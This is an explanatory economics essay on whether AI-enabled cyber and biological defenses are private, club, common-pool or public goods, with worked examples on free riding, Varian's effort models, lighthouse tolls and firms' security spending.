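# Which AI-enabled defenses are private, club or public goods

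## What makes a defense a private, club, common-pool or public good?

An AI-enabled defense is a protective measure in which artificial intelligence (AI) does a substantial part of the finding, designing, repairing or monitoring. One example in cybersecurity is a language model that reads the source code of a widely used program, finds a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could use) and drafts a patch (a software change that removes the flaw). An example in biology is a machine-learning system that compares the genetic material in a city's sewage with the usual mix each week and alerts health officials when an unfamiliar virus starts to spread.

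A defense costs money to build and run, and it can protect people who paid nothing. Economists sort goods, which include services and information, partly by how easily people can benefit without paying. This helps predict who will pay. A firm will readily buy a defense if it keeps the benefits, but it may hold off if the defense would protect it anyway, hoping that somebody else will pay. Economists call this free riding.

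### The two tests

Rivalry is the degree to which one person's use of a good leaves less for others. A dose of vaccine is rival because only one person can receive it. The recipe for the vaccine is non-rival, since a second factory can follow it without stopping the first from using it.

Excludability is the degree to which a provider can, at reasonable cost, keep non-payers from benefiting. A security company can cut off a customer who stops paying for monitoring, but a city that has stopped an outbreak cannot withhold that protection from residents who paid no tax.

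Crossing the two tests gives four classes:

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a dose of vaccine, an hour of a hired security analyst | Club good: a subscription feed of data on current attacks |
| **Hard to exclude** | Common-pool resource: the reviewing time of a volunteer who looks after free software | Public good: a published patch, the absence of an epidemic |

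Paul Samuelson began the table in 1954 with what he called a collective consumption good, which each person can consume without reducing anyone else's consumption. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. Cole and McGinnis, who tell this history in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, credit Samuelson with both tests, rivalry and excludability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces excludability to Richard Musgrave in 1959.

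Cole and McGinnis illustrate common-pool goods with a fishery. A fish belongs to whoever catches it, but the fish still in the sea are open to all, so each crew has a reason to take more before the others do. The time of a maintainer, a person who reviews and accepts changes to an open-source project (software whose code anyone may read and reuse), can be a similar resource. Anyone may report a flaw, and each report the maintainer reads leaves less time for the rest.

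Few real goods are pure examples of any class in the table. Buchanan wrote, in a line that heads Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023), that "few, if any, goods satisfy the conditions of extreme collectiveness". Samuelson also presented his collective good as a deliberately extreme case and expected most government activity to be a blend of the extremes. A defense is therefore best described by how closely it fits each class.

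### How much is enough, and who pays

Samuelson used two equations to distinguish private goods from collective goods. *Social Goods*, a set of extracts kept by Knowledge Ecology International, reproduces them in part. Two people's consumption of a private good adds up to the total (X₁ + X₂ = X), while each person consumes the whole of a collective good (X₁ = X and X₂ = X). Fixes to a shared program are an example of a collective good, because if an AI system removes ten flaws, every user has a program with ten fewer flaws.

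His rule for how much to provide follows from this. Call the gain from one more unit the marginal benefit (MB) and the cost of one more unit the marginal cost (MC). For a private good, the efficient point comes where each buyer's own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, since each unit goes to one buyer. An extra unit of a public good reaches everybody at once, so the gains have to be added up before anyone compares them with the cost:

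MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Supply below that level is underprovision. A buyer who looks only at her own gain will stop too early, or never start.

The test is simpler when a defense is all-or-nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a good is worth providing if the maximum amounts that people would each pay for it add up to more than it costs.

In a hypothetical case, forty firms use the same software library, which is ready-made code that programmers build into their products. Repairing it costs 100. Twenty of the firms would gain 8 each from a repair, and the other twenty would gain 2 each. If the repair is free to all, it is worth 160 + 40 = 200 in total, twice its cost. But no firm gains more than 8, so none will pay 100 for it alone.

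Suppose instead that a company makes the repair, finds a way to keep non-buyers from using it, and offers it at one price.

| Price | Firms that buy | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 40 | 80 at most | Fails to cover the cost |
| Above 2 but below 5 | 20 | Below 100 | Fails to cover the cost |
| 5 to 8 | 20 | 100 to 160 | Covers the cost; 20 firms go without |
| Above 8 | 0 | 0 | Fails to cover the cost |

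Exclusion therefore gets the repair made at any price from 5 to 8, but it wastes 40 of benefit because half the firms stay exposed, even though protecting them would cost nothing more. The net gain is 60, instead of the 100 that free access would have given. In a chapter available on Econlib as *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, Buchanan made the general point that excluding anyone from a pure public good that already exists is inefficient, because additional users add nothing to the cost.

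Charging different prices would avoid the waste. If the twenty high-gain firms paid 4 each and the twenty low-gain firms paid 1 each, the company would collect exactly 100 and all forty would have the repair. But the firms are hard to tell apart, since a firm that gains 8 has every reason to claim it gains only 2. Governments face the same problem. An ideal tax would charge each citizen according to their own marginal benefit (economists call these Lindahl taxes), but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can observe those benefits and people have reason to understate them. A flat levy of 2.50 on every firm would raise the 100 and protect everyone without this information, but it would leave the twenty low-gain firms 0.50 each worse off than if nobody had repaired anything.

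The same numbers can be used to work out how many passes over the library are worthwhile. If a second pass cost another 100 and found flaws half as damaging, it would be worth 4 to each of twenty firms and 1 to each of the others. The total gain would be 100, equal to the cost. A third pass that cost the same and found still less would not be worthwhile.

Buchanan's theory of clubs starts with people who share the cost of a good and can exclude outsiders. According to *Retrospectives*, an essay on his work in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he saw clubs as a way to price shared goods individually, so that each member pays exactly what they want to. That would solve the problem of the forty firms if the firms sorted themselves honestly.

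The theory also has an answer to how large a club should be. Let *n* identical members split a cost *C* equally, and let *B(n)* be what each member gets out of the good, which falls as the place fills up. Each member's net gain, *B(n) − C/n*, is greatest where the harm from one more member's crowding equals the saving from one more person to share the bill:

−B′(n) = C/n²

A swimming pool club has a finite best size because swimmers crowd each other. A patch works as well on the millionth computer as on the first, so a club that owns one has no such limit, and each member keeps gaining a little as the club grows. On grounds of crowding alone, that club should let everybody in. A club that shares knowledge of an unrepaired flaw has a reason to stay small, because every new member might leak it to an attacker.

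### Two things easily mistaken for a public good

An externality is a gain or loss that falls on someone outside the decision or sale that caused it. A standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a beekeeper whose bees pollinate the orchard next door. The neighbor benefits without paying, but the honey is still a private good. Public goods create externalities because they benefit people who didn't help pay for them. But an externality doesn't make something a public good, since many externalities come from things people buy for themselves.

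Security has many such cases. Arce (2022), in *Cybersecurity For Defense Economists*, notes that one user's protection can benefit others by stopping malicious software from spreading to them, while a firewall can harm others by diverting attacks to them. In both cases the buyer still gets much of the benefit they paid for. A market will therefore supply some of this protection, though probably the wrong amount, and a modest subsidy or liability rule may be enough to correct it. In the case of the forty firms, nothing happens until somebody provides the full 100. It therefore seems worth distinguishing the two ideas, even though people describe both as market failures.

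People also confuse public goods with whatever is good for the public. In economics, whether a good is public has little to do with who provides it or how much it matters. Vaccine doses are private goods even when governments buy them, and patches that companies publish free of charge are public goods. Cole and McGinnis report that Elinor Ostrom constantly reminded her readers to distinguish the type of resource from the institutions that manage it.

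The phrase "digital public good" can also mislead. It is a certification label for open software, data, standards and content that serve development goals and meet certain safeguards. In the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, writes that "open" describes a system's license, while "public good" describes who benefits. People who lack the computing power, data and expertise to run an openly licensed AI system may be unable to use it, and according to Marwala, no AI system had yet earned the label. In economic terms, the published code is a public good, but the computers needed to run it are private goods that an open license does not supply.

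### Exclusion is often a choice

Rivalry mostly follows from the nature of a good, but excludability depends much more on how people control access to it. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to radio, and digital technology has since made it possible to exclude non-payers. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economist Harold Demsetz for the idea that cars would be non-excludable if locks became illegal or the state stopped prosecuting theft. Rayamajhee and Paniagua (2020) go further in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, arguing that a good has no fixed class because its class changes with institutions.

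The simplest way to exclude others from a defense is to keep it secret. Arce reports that in 2021 an analyst at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, found the Log4Shell vulnerability in open-source software from Apache, and the company notified Apache. The Chinese government penalized Alibaba Cloud for doing so. Some months later, by Arce's account, a subsidiary of the same company found another serious flaw, Spring4Shell, and gave no public notice. Outsiders learned of it by watching Chinese firms install patches. Nothing about the flaws themselves explains why knowledge of the first was shared widely while knowledge of the second was kept within a group. The second case also shows that secrecy can fail, because using a defense can reveal it.

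Contracts can keep a defense exclusive where secrecy alone would not. For example, a company that sells data on attacks can forbid subscribers to pass it on. A patent on a drug design is stronger than a contract, since it binds even people who work out the design themselves. A milder method is to delay access. If paying members receive a patch this week and everyone else receives it next month, the patch is a club good first and a public good afterwards.

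States can also exclude others from a defense. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point to United States executive orders of January 2025 that moved toward restricting transfers of AI technology abroad. They suggest such measures could divide the world into countries with AI and countries without it. A defense that depends on a restricted model might then be open to everyone within a group of countries but to no one outside it.

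The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion, which the economist Tyler Cowen credits to Boudewijn Bouckaert, that some goods are public because governments provide them, rather than the reverse. The reasoning is that if the state gives a good away, nobody has a reason to invent a way of charging for it. This looks too strong as a general theory, but it is a good reason not to infer a defense's class from how people pay for it today.

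Some benefits of a defense cannot be withheld from particular people. A manufacturer can refuse to sell someone a vaccine dose, but it cannot stop her from benefiting when the people around her are vaccinated and infect her less often.

### The layers of a defense

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good unless a patent protects it, from any particular steam engine, which is a private good. Most defenses also have parts that are different types of goods, so it helps to separate four layers: discovery, repair, distribution and use.

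When someone discovers a flaw in an open-source library, that knowledge is non-rival. The finder can keep it secret, sell it to a few buyers or publish it, so discovery may be a club good or a public good depending on what the finder decides. The patch that repairs the flaw is also non-rival, but somebody has to check it, and the checker's time is rival. The patch may reach users through the upstream project, the original from which they all take their copies, and then nobody is excluded. It may also come from a company that supplies patches only to its customers.

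The use of a patch is mostly private. Each firm must install the patch on its own machines with its own staff, and doing so mainly protects its own network, with some spillover to others. A firm that never installs a free patch benefits only to the extent that other firms have installed it.

The parts of a biological defense differ in similar ways. The genetic sequence of a new virus is knowledge that its discoverers can publish or withhold. A vaccine design is non-rival and patentable. Clinics distribute doses one by one, and each dose is a private good that also lowers the risk to other people when it is used.

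AI may make one layer much cheaper without changing the others. A model that finds flaws at low cost can add to the backlog of a maintainer who has no more time than before to deal with them. Which class of good "AI bug-finding" belongs to therefore depends on which layer the money is meant to pay for.

### One label for all of cybersecurity

Several writers have tried to classify cybersecurity as a whole, and their attempts show the problems with doing so. In the boldest recent attempt, *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (Dykstra and Yurcik, 2026) argues that cybersecurity has the classic properties of a public good, that markets therefore underinvest in it, and that government coordination is economically necessary.

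They mistakenly explain "non-excludable" as meaning that one party's use does not prevent another's, which describes non-rivalry. They then define "non-rivalrous" in nearly the same terms, so they never test excludability separately, and not all of their examples would have passed. They cite an organization that hardens its own systems and so forces attackers to develop new methods. That organization is protecting itself, and the benefit to others is an externality. They also cite researchers who disclose vulnerabilities, which does fit the "public good" label because the researchers have chosen to publish. Another example is organizations that share threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. When a bank shares it with partners, as in their longer illustration, the partners form a club.

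Much of their conclusion can still hold. A firm that spends only until its own gain equals its own cost will ignore the benefits to others, and that argument depends on externalities, not non-excludability. Their central proposal, a national system for collecting and publishing statistics on breaches and on which protections work, is also close to a real public good, at least if the government publishes the results. The problem is the step from "cybersecurity is a public good" to a federal role across the board. By that reasoning, the state might end up paying for firewalls that companies would have bought anyway.

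In 2019, the philosopher Taddeo had already objected to treating the field as one thing. She divides it into robustness (how well a system keeps working as intended when it receives faulty inputs), resilience (detecting threats and anomalies, often by monitoring users and traffic) and response (acting against an attack, for which some vendors already sold semi-autonomous products). She argues that robustness is a club good, because one person's use doesn't leave less for others but its cost excludes some people. She thinks societies should manage it as a public good because they depend on it, with the public sector paying part of the cost of standards, certification and testing. She would not extend this to resilience or response, because monitoring threatens privacy and counterattacks risk escalation.

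She is right to divide the field, and right that "public good" is an economic term that societies may still choose to act on for moral reasons. But her dividing line does not follow the two tests. She grants that, economically, one could start treating resilience and response as public goods too, but she holds back because of the harm they might do. That may be a good reason for a government not to promote them, but it doesn't settle whether a market would pay for them.

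Robustness can involve more than one type of good. A carefully tested design for a connected camera is non-rival because its maker can reuse it in every unit, but each camera is a private good. A rule that every camera on sale must meet a minimum standard stops makers from reserving sound designs for richer customers, but a household still has to buy the camera. Taddeo recommends choosing not to exclude people by price, and that choice can apply to a good that sellers are able to exclude them from.

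Arce uses several labels for cybersecurity. He describes the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system as public goods for its authorized users, though under the table's definitions they are club goods, because authorized users share them and others are excluded. He calls the security of a cloud computing service an impure public good, since the provider and its customers both contribute to it and each also benefits privately. He describes an individual's security, on another view, as a private good with externalities. He also describes poorly secured household devices as a common-pool resource for criminals, who take them over and combine them into networks for attacks. These labels do not conflict, because each is reasonable for the part of cybersecurity it describes.

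The case for state provision often starts from externalities alone. Gaurav Keerthi, a former deputy commissioner of cybersecurity for Singapore, argues in RSIS's *Is Cybersecurity a Public or Private Good?* (2023) that security benefits third parties, that people will therefore buy too little of it, and that the state should provide it as a public good. He is right that people will buy too little, but it doesn't follow that the state should provide security as a public good, as the beekeeper's honey shows. Two of the four methods he lists, regulation of key providers and tax incentives for firms, are ordinary remedies for externalities and work without turning security into a public good. He also thinks the state should supply only a baseline, while people go on buying their own door locks.

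One item in that baseline is a national service that screens the internet's address system, the directory that turns a website's name into a computer's numerical address. The service can refuse to connect users to addresses known to be malicious. Its operator could limit it to subscribers, so it is a club good by the two tests. A government that opens it to everyone is giving away a club good. This may well be sensible, because while the service has spare capacity, turning a user away saves almost nothing.

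## When does a public good get paid for anyway?

If a provider cannot reserve a defense for people who pay, economists usually expect too little of it. Their reasoning, the free-rider argument, has five premises:

1. The provider cannot keep non-payers from benefiting, at least not at reasonable cost.
2. Each beneficiary compares its own gain with its own cost and gets nothing else from contributing.
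3. No single beneficiary gains as much as the defense costs.
4. If one party holds back, others can make up for it, so nobody's contribution is indispensable.
5. The beneficiaries have no way to bind one another to pay.

When all five conditions hold, each party does best by waiting for the others to pay for the defense, so it ends up too small or is never built. All five hold for the forty firms that share a software library, where a repair costs 100 and no firm would gain more than 8 from it.

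Any of the premises can be false for a particular defense. A provider may find a way to charge, or one beneficiary may gain so much that it pays the full cost. A donor may get publicity in return for its money. Some defenses work only if everybody does their part, so nobody can free ride on the others. People can also promise money on the condition that others pay too.

### How separate efforts combine

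Economists long assumed that the total supply of a public good was the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that people supply different amounts under other aggregation rules (ways of combining contributions into a total). Varian later applied three such rules to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

Under **total effort**, protection depends on the sum of everyone's work. If several firms each pay for an AI system to search a shared library for flaws, every hour of searching adds to the same total.

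Under **weakest link**, protection depends on the smallest contribution. Companies on a shared payment network are in this position if an intruder who breaks into any one of them can reach the rest. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) points out that one weak password can have the same effect inside a single organization.

Under **best shot**, only the largest contribution counts. When several laboratories use AI to design a vaccine against the same new virus, the world benefits mainly from the best design.

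In Varian's model, each party chooses how much effort to make, and the combined effort F determines the probability P that the system keeps working. A party that values a working system at v gets v × P, minus the cost of its own effort. Varian leaves the shape of P open, but a convenient choice is P = 1 − e^(−F), with each unit of effort costing 1. The first unit then raises the chance of success from zero to 63 percent and the second raises it only to 86 percent. A party acting alone stops when one more unit would bring in just what it costs:

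v × e^(−F) = 1, so F = ln v

Suppose a bank values protection at 10 and a shop values it at 4. Alone, the bank would choose ln 10 = 2.30 and the shop ln 4 = 1.39. Under total effort, the bank still supplies 2.30, and the shop supplies nothing because that is more than it would choose alone. The best level for the two together counts both their gains, so it solves 14 × e^(−F) = 1, which gives F = ln 14 = 2.64.

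Under weakest link, neither gains anything by doing more than the other. The most they will both do is 1.39, the level at which the shop stops. Each extra unit of protection costs the two together 2, because both have to make the effort, so the best level for them jointly solves 14 × e^(−F) = 2, which gives F = ln 7 ≈ 1.95 each.

The table adds a hundred parties who each value protection at 1.5.

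| Rule and parties | They supply | Best for all together | Chance the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort, 10 and 4 | 2.30 | 2.64 | 90% instead of 93% |
| Weakest link, 10 and 4 | 1.39 each | 1.95 each | 75% instead of 86% |
| Total effort, 100 parties at 1.5 | 0.41 | 5.01 | 33% instead of 99% |
| Weakest link, 100 parties at 1.5 | 0.41 each | 0.41 each | 33% in both cases |

Varian shows that the result in the last row holds for any number of identical parties. Everyone has to make the effort themselves, and each party's share of the joint gain equals its share of the joint cost, so what is best for one is best for all. The protection is poor because it is expensive, not because anyone is free riding. Hirshleifer also found that underprovision is milder under weakest link than under total effort. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when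 a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

That reassuring result depends on the parties being alike. For the bank and the shop, the shortfall is larger under weakest link (0.56 each) than under total effort (0.34), because whoever cares least sets the level. Both may even do nothing if each expects the other to do nothing, since neither can improve matters alone. Varian thinks the 1.39 outcome is more likely because both prefer it. It becomes the only outcome if one of them moves first and the other can see what it did.

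The bank could also pay the shop. Raising both efforts to 1.95 would cost each of them 0.56 more and would be worth 1.07 to the bank and 0.43 to the shop. If the bank pays the shop 0.20, both gain. A large company may therefore benefit from paying for a small supplier's security.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the bank again supplying 2.30. This seems to overlook a second stable outcome, in which the shop supplies 1.39 and the bank supplies nothing. Once the shop has supplied 1.39, the bank would add 0.92 under total effort, but under best shot it would have to supply the full 2.30 itself. That would leave it with 6.70, compared with 7.50 if it relies on the shop's protection and spends nothing. Both are then less protected than if the bank had supplied 2.30, which fits Hirshleifer's finding that best shot makes underprovision worse.

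Even under total effort, the bank can leave the shop to contribute by committing in advance to contributing nothing itself. The shop then supplies 1.39, and the bank again ends up with 7.50. The commitment has to be believable, because once the shop had contributed, the bank would be tempted to add to it. Varian concludes that security is highest when the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost has to decide first.

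The party that pays may also not be the one that can do the work at the lowest cost. Suppose the shop is replaced by an AI developer that values the system at 4 but can search its code at half the bank's cost. The bank still does all the work, because its ratio of benefit to cost is 10 and the developer's is 8. Their combined benefit, net of cost, would be higher if the developer did the work instead and continued to 3.33.

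Grossklags and colleagues add a private alternative, self-insurance, such as keeping backups. They distinguish it from protection because backups reduce a firm's losses whatever everyone else does. If backups cut the bank's losses by 60 percent, the bank values shared protection at 4 instead of 10, and total effort falls from 2.30 to 1.39. That fall leaves the shop worse off, even though buying backups was sensible for the bank.

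The law can close these gaps. In the total-effort case, fining the bank 4 whenever the system fails makes it act as if it valued protection at 14, so it supplies 2.64. Varian shows that in the weakest-link case, making someone pay for every failure does not work in general. A court has to set a standard of care, here 1.95, and charge whoever falls below it for the other party's losses.

### When one party gains enough to pay alone

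The supply of protection depends on how the benefit is spread as well as how large it is. A hundred parties who value protection at 1.5 each have 150 at stake, more than ten times as much as the bank and the shop, yet under total effort they supply less than a fifth as much effort. If one party instead has 100 of the 150 and the other ninety-nine share the remaining 50, that one party supplies ln 100 = 4.61 by itself, and the system works 99 percent of the time. The parties lose about two-thirds of the net gain they could have had when the benefit is evenly spread, but less than a tenth of one percent when one party holds most of it.

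Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it even if that member has to bear the whole cost. The forty firms would become a privileged group if a cloud company that gained 120 from the repair joined them. The cloud company would pay the full cost of 100, and the forty firms would get the repair for free.

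In that case the free riding does no harm, because the repair is all-or-nothing and there is nothing left to add. Dourado's *Is there a cybersecurity market failure* applies Buchanan and Stubblebine's concept of an inframarginal externality to security policy, where outsiders benefit from the amount that already exists but would gain nothing from a little more. Its broader point, that a spillover does not prove a market failure, is right for a repair of this kind. It is less reassuring where more effort always adds a little more protection, as with the bank's 2.30 against the ideal 2.64.

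A group with several large beneficiaries may do worse at funding a public good than a group with one. A review of Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate* gives the example of a missile system to deflect an asteroid. A single nation might gain more from the system than it costs, but its leaders would still prefer that another capable country pay.

Two firms that each gain 150 from a repair costing 100 have the same problem. Suppose they decide at the same moment, without talking. A firm that pays nets 50 for certain. A firm that waits gets 150 if the other pays, so the two choices are equally good when the other pays one time in three. If both firms pay with that probability, neither pays in 44 percent of cases. With ten such firms, each pays less often, and the chance that none pays rises to 64 percent. Firms that can talk to each other should do better, though they will still argue over who pays.

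Whether a defense gets paid for also depends on how many people the threat affects, because a narrow threat concentrates the benefit of defending against it. Coyne and Goodman (2020) argue in *Polycentric Defense* that economists too readily treat defense as a good for a whole nation, when many threats concern one city or one building. The same applies to software. A flaw in code that runs only in power stations concerns a few utilities, each with much to lose, while a flaw in a program on every phone does most users very little harm.

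### Tolls for lighthouses

The lighthouse has been economists' main example in arguments about charging for public goods. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build one for personal gain unless the state rewarded them out of a compulsory levy, because ships at sea could not be made to pay a toll. Samuelson later used lighthouses in his textbook as an example of something governments naturally provide.

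*The Lighthouse in Economics* (Coase, 1974) reports that private individuals in England built at least ten lighthouses between 1610 and 1675, while Trinity House, the seamen's guild with official authority over navigation marks, built none. Of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales in 1820, private operators ran 22 and private individuals had built 34. Agents at the ports charged each ship a toll based on its size and the lighthouses it had passed.

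Private lighthouses were risky businesses but could pay very well. Henry Winstanley spent £8,000 on one on the Eddystone rocks and had taken in £4,000 when a storm destroyed it and killed him in 1703. After Parliament decided in 1836 that Trinity House should buy out the remaining private owners, the Skerries lighthouse sold for £445,000.

The main reply to Coase is that these tolls were not ordinary prices. A builder usually obtained a patent from the Crown, here meaning the right to build a light and charge tolls for it. In *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*, Bertrand re-examined the history using Coase's own method and challenged his conclusion that England had a relatively efficient system of private finance. Candela and Geloso (2018), in *The lightship in economics*, quote her finding that the Crown fixed the dues and could fine or imprison shipowners who refused to pay.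 They report a consensus that for-profit lighthouses existed only because the state helped collect the money. The article *Lighthouses* reports that later studies have found various mixes of private and public finance.

Part of what Coase found still holds after this reply. Private investors chose the sites and risked their own money, and the state did not have to own the lights. But the state did supply the means of charging, and without that the lighthouse would have been much closer to the case Mill described. A government that wants a defense built can sometimes do the same by creating a right to collect payment and letting others build it.

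Candela and Geloso think they have found a case in which the state did not help. In 1731 David Avery and Robert Hamblin moored a ship with lanterns on its mast at the Nore, a sandbank in the Thames estuary. Their patent covered the invention but gave them no power to collect tolls. They raised money in advance by subscription and asked for sixpence per voyage from ships under 100 tons, a shilling from ships of 100 to 200 tons and one and a half shillings from larger ones. Merchants liked the service, but Trinity House opposed it as a threat to its rights and blocked the two men's plans for more lightships.

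Candela and Geloso estimate that the dues could have brought in at least £675 a year, in 1832 money, against running costs of £298 to £345. They chose assumptions that would understate revenue and overstate cost. But they calculated the revenue from the advertised rates, so we don't know how many captains sailed past without paying. Avery put the cost of the project at £2,000, or about £3,500 in 1832 money. If all of that went on building and fitting out, the dues alone, without the subscriptions, would have taken nine to eleven years to pay it back, and the independent venture seems to have lasted only about two. The venture is good evidence that people will voluntarily pay for a shared defense at the start, but weaker evidence that they will keep paying.

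The subscriptions may be the more useful part of the story. Candela and Geloso cite the economist Earl Brubaker's point that a producer can always exclude everybody from a good that does not exist yet. The producer collects promises and starts work only if they cover the cost. If the twenty firms that gain most from the library repair each promise 5, on condition that the total reaches 100, every promise is needed. A firm that withdraws saves 5 and loses a repair worth 8. The scheme turns a total-effort problem into something like a weakest-link problem. It fails if firms suspect that someone else will cover the shortfall, because each then has a reason not to promise.

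### Selling the defense with something else

Ships could avoid paying for the Nore lightship while at sea, but not when they entered a British port. Harold Demsetz made the general argument, which Candela and Geloso apply to the Nore, that a seller can make a public good excludable by bundling it with a product people have to buy. Any such bundle will have gaps. Coase noted that ships that never called at a British port escaped the tolls.

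Software companies bundle patches with programs, so the price of an operating system also covers its future repairs. This works because rivals do not sell the same program. Suppose instead that a cloud company repairs the open-source library for 100 and recovers this by charging its twenty largest customers 5 more each. A competitor can use the same repaired library without the extra charge and take those customers. Bundling funds a shared defense only if the seller has something competitors cannot copy, or if customers have other reasons to stay.

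A more ambitious version of the case for markets, from 2024, draws on the economist Israel Kirzner, who described entrepreneurs as people who notice a market's errors and profit by correcting them. On this view, a supposed failure in the market for security is an opportunity that nobody has taken yet.

Patching is the leading example. In the early years of personal computing, many software makers fixed flaws slowly or not at all. Customers and security consultants began to publish the flaws in full, which helped attackers but embarrassed the makers, and some of Microsoft's customers threatened to leave. Microsoft made security a priority in 2002 and began releasing patches monthly in 2003. In one count, the share of flaws that software makers patched before they became public rose from 40 percent in 2005 to more than 85 percent in 2008–2011.

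This progress is evidence against the claim that markets never improve security by themselves, but Microsoft could recover its costs through the price of Windows. The other examples are login products that require a second proof of identity, which companies sell to individual customers, and clubs that share data on attacks with their members. In each case, the provider could exclude non-payers. In the count of patches, companies also repaired their products faster than non-profit open-source organizations did, as one would expect if the ability to charge was a major reason for the repairs.

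The correction also depended on people who published flaws for everyone to read, and that information was itself a public good. The argument also sets no date by which entrepreneurs should have solved a problem, so any remaining failure can count as an opportunity they haven't taken yet. Athey, Gandal and Moore (2025) are more cautious in *Systemic Cyber Risk*. They think policy makers can get much better security from markets by shaping them with incentives and regulation and by providing digital public goods.

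### What spending by banks can prove

Powell (2005), in *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, examined the question using the financial services industry. Financial firms were spending heavily on security, hiring security staff and adopting many technologies. He argued that they would not do this if cybersecurity were purely a public good, and that they did not appear to be waiting for other companies to innovate. He concluded that the government need not worry about a general market failure, and warned that regulators might require firms to spend more on security than they would lose from breaches.

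The evidence refutes the claim that all cybersecurity is a public good. A bank that secures its accounts keeps much of the benefit, so it pays for the security. Coyne and Goodman give the similar example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets the police find a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so it also protects other drivers, but some people still buy it to protect their own cars.

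It is much weaker evidence that spending is high enough. In the Varian example, the bank pays for everything and still stops at 2.30 instead of 2.64. The hundred small parties spend only a twelfth of what would be best for them. Someone who saw only their spending could not tell how large the gap was. Financial firms are also a favorable case, because attackers who break in can steal money directly.

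Total spending also mixes different types of goods. According to *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs of the Provision* (Kobayashi 2005), uncoordinated spending on private security goods, such as locks and safes, can produce too much security. One reason may be that a better lock sends the burglar next door, so the neighbor buys one too. Kobayashi contrasts these with public security goods, such as information. An industry could therefore overspend on guarding its own premises and underspend on shared knowledge about attackers, while Powell's totals still looked adequate.

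### Gifts that buy a reputation

Some people pay for a public good without expecting to profit from it. Hermits and religious orders, for example, kept some of the early lighthouses. Companies that give money or AI tools to open-source projects may have mixed motives, plausibly including the goodwill of customers, programmers and regulators. Only the donor receives that goodwill, even though anyone can use the defense, so the donor is partly paying for a private benefit.

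Varian's model can show how much goodwill increases the supply of a defense. Suppose that each unit of effort costs 1 and brings the donor goodwill worth 0.50. The hundred parties who value protection at 1.5 then together supply ln 3 = 1.10 units instead of 0.41, but the best level is 5.01. To reach it, goodwill would have to be worth 0.99 per unit, so donors would be supplying the last unit almost entirely for the publicity.

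Companies that give to improve their reputation probably also favor work that attracts news coverage, such as using AI to find a serious flaw in famous software, over routine work, such as paying somebody to answer error reports for ten years. Donors can also stop when attention moves elsewhere. Gifts therefore seem better suited to starting a defense than to maintaining one.

### Three questions to ask of any defense

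**Can the provider charge?** It might do so through a contract, a legal right to collect payment or a product sold with the defense. A rival must not be able to offer the same protection without bearing its cost.

**Does any one beneficiary gain more than the whole cost?** The largest single gain matters here, not the total, because a large total can consist of gains too small to persuade anyone to pay. If several parties would each gain more than the cost, it also matters whether they can agree on who pays.

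**Does a buyer exist before the harm?** Merchants sailing into London knew the Nore sandbank and passed it on every voyage, so Avery and Hamblin had customers from the first night. Many defenses guard against rarer dangers. Suppose a defense costs 100 and would save a firm 2,000 in an attack that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. It is worth 20 in its first year and about 200 if it lasts ten years, before any discount for delay. A firm that plans ten years ahead should buy it, but a manager who has to justify next year's budget may not. After an attack, the firm would gladly have paid for the defense, but it can't buy one that nobody funded earlier.

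## When a firm secures its own network, who else gains or loses?

A firm's protection of its own network comes closest to a private good of all AI-enabled defenses. An analyst who spends an hour on one bank's alerts cannot spend that hour on another's, and the same goes for the computing power that checks the bank's traffic. The bank decides who gets the service. It also prevents its own losses, so it has a reason to pay even if nobody else does.

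AI now does several parts of this work. Detection systems compare logins and network traffic with the firm's usual pattern, and triage systems rank the resulting alerts so that analysts see the serious ones first. Language models check the firm's code for flaws. Automated response tools can cut an infected machine off from the network before a person has looked at it. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) describes two more uses: giving early warning of odd behavior in industrial control systems and detecting the first signs of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

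The evidence is better for some of these uses than for others. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The finding is specific, though it is a company's account of its own product. Kertai and Castro offer no measurements of detection, triage or response, and Khalid's *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage* cites 2023 research in which software learned to generate network traffic that AI-based defenses failed to detect.

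The trained AI model is non-rival because a vendor can serve another customer without taking it away from the others. It is a club good funded by subscriptions, while the computing and staff time remain private goods. This market can fail even without free riding. Khalid points out that small firms often cannot judge how good a vendor's protection is, and compares this to George Akerlof's market for used cars, where buyers who cannot recognize quality will not pay extra for it, so good sellers drop out.

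### How much should a firm spend on itself?

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed the standard model of this decision in 2002. In the notation of a later review, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a firm has a probability *v* of suffering a breach that would cost it *L*, so its expected loss is *vL*. If it spends *z* on security, the probability falls to *S(z, v)*, which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function. The firm's net gain is

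[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

It should keep spending until one more dollar cuts the expected loss by only one dollar.

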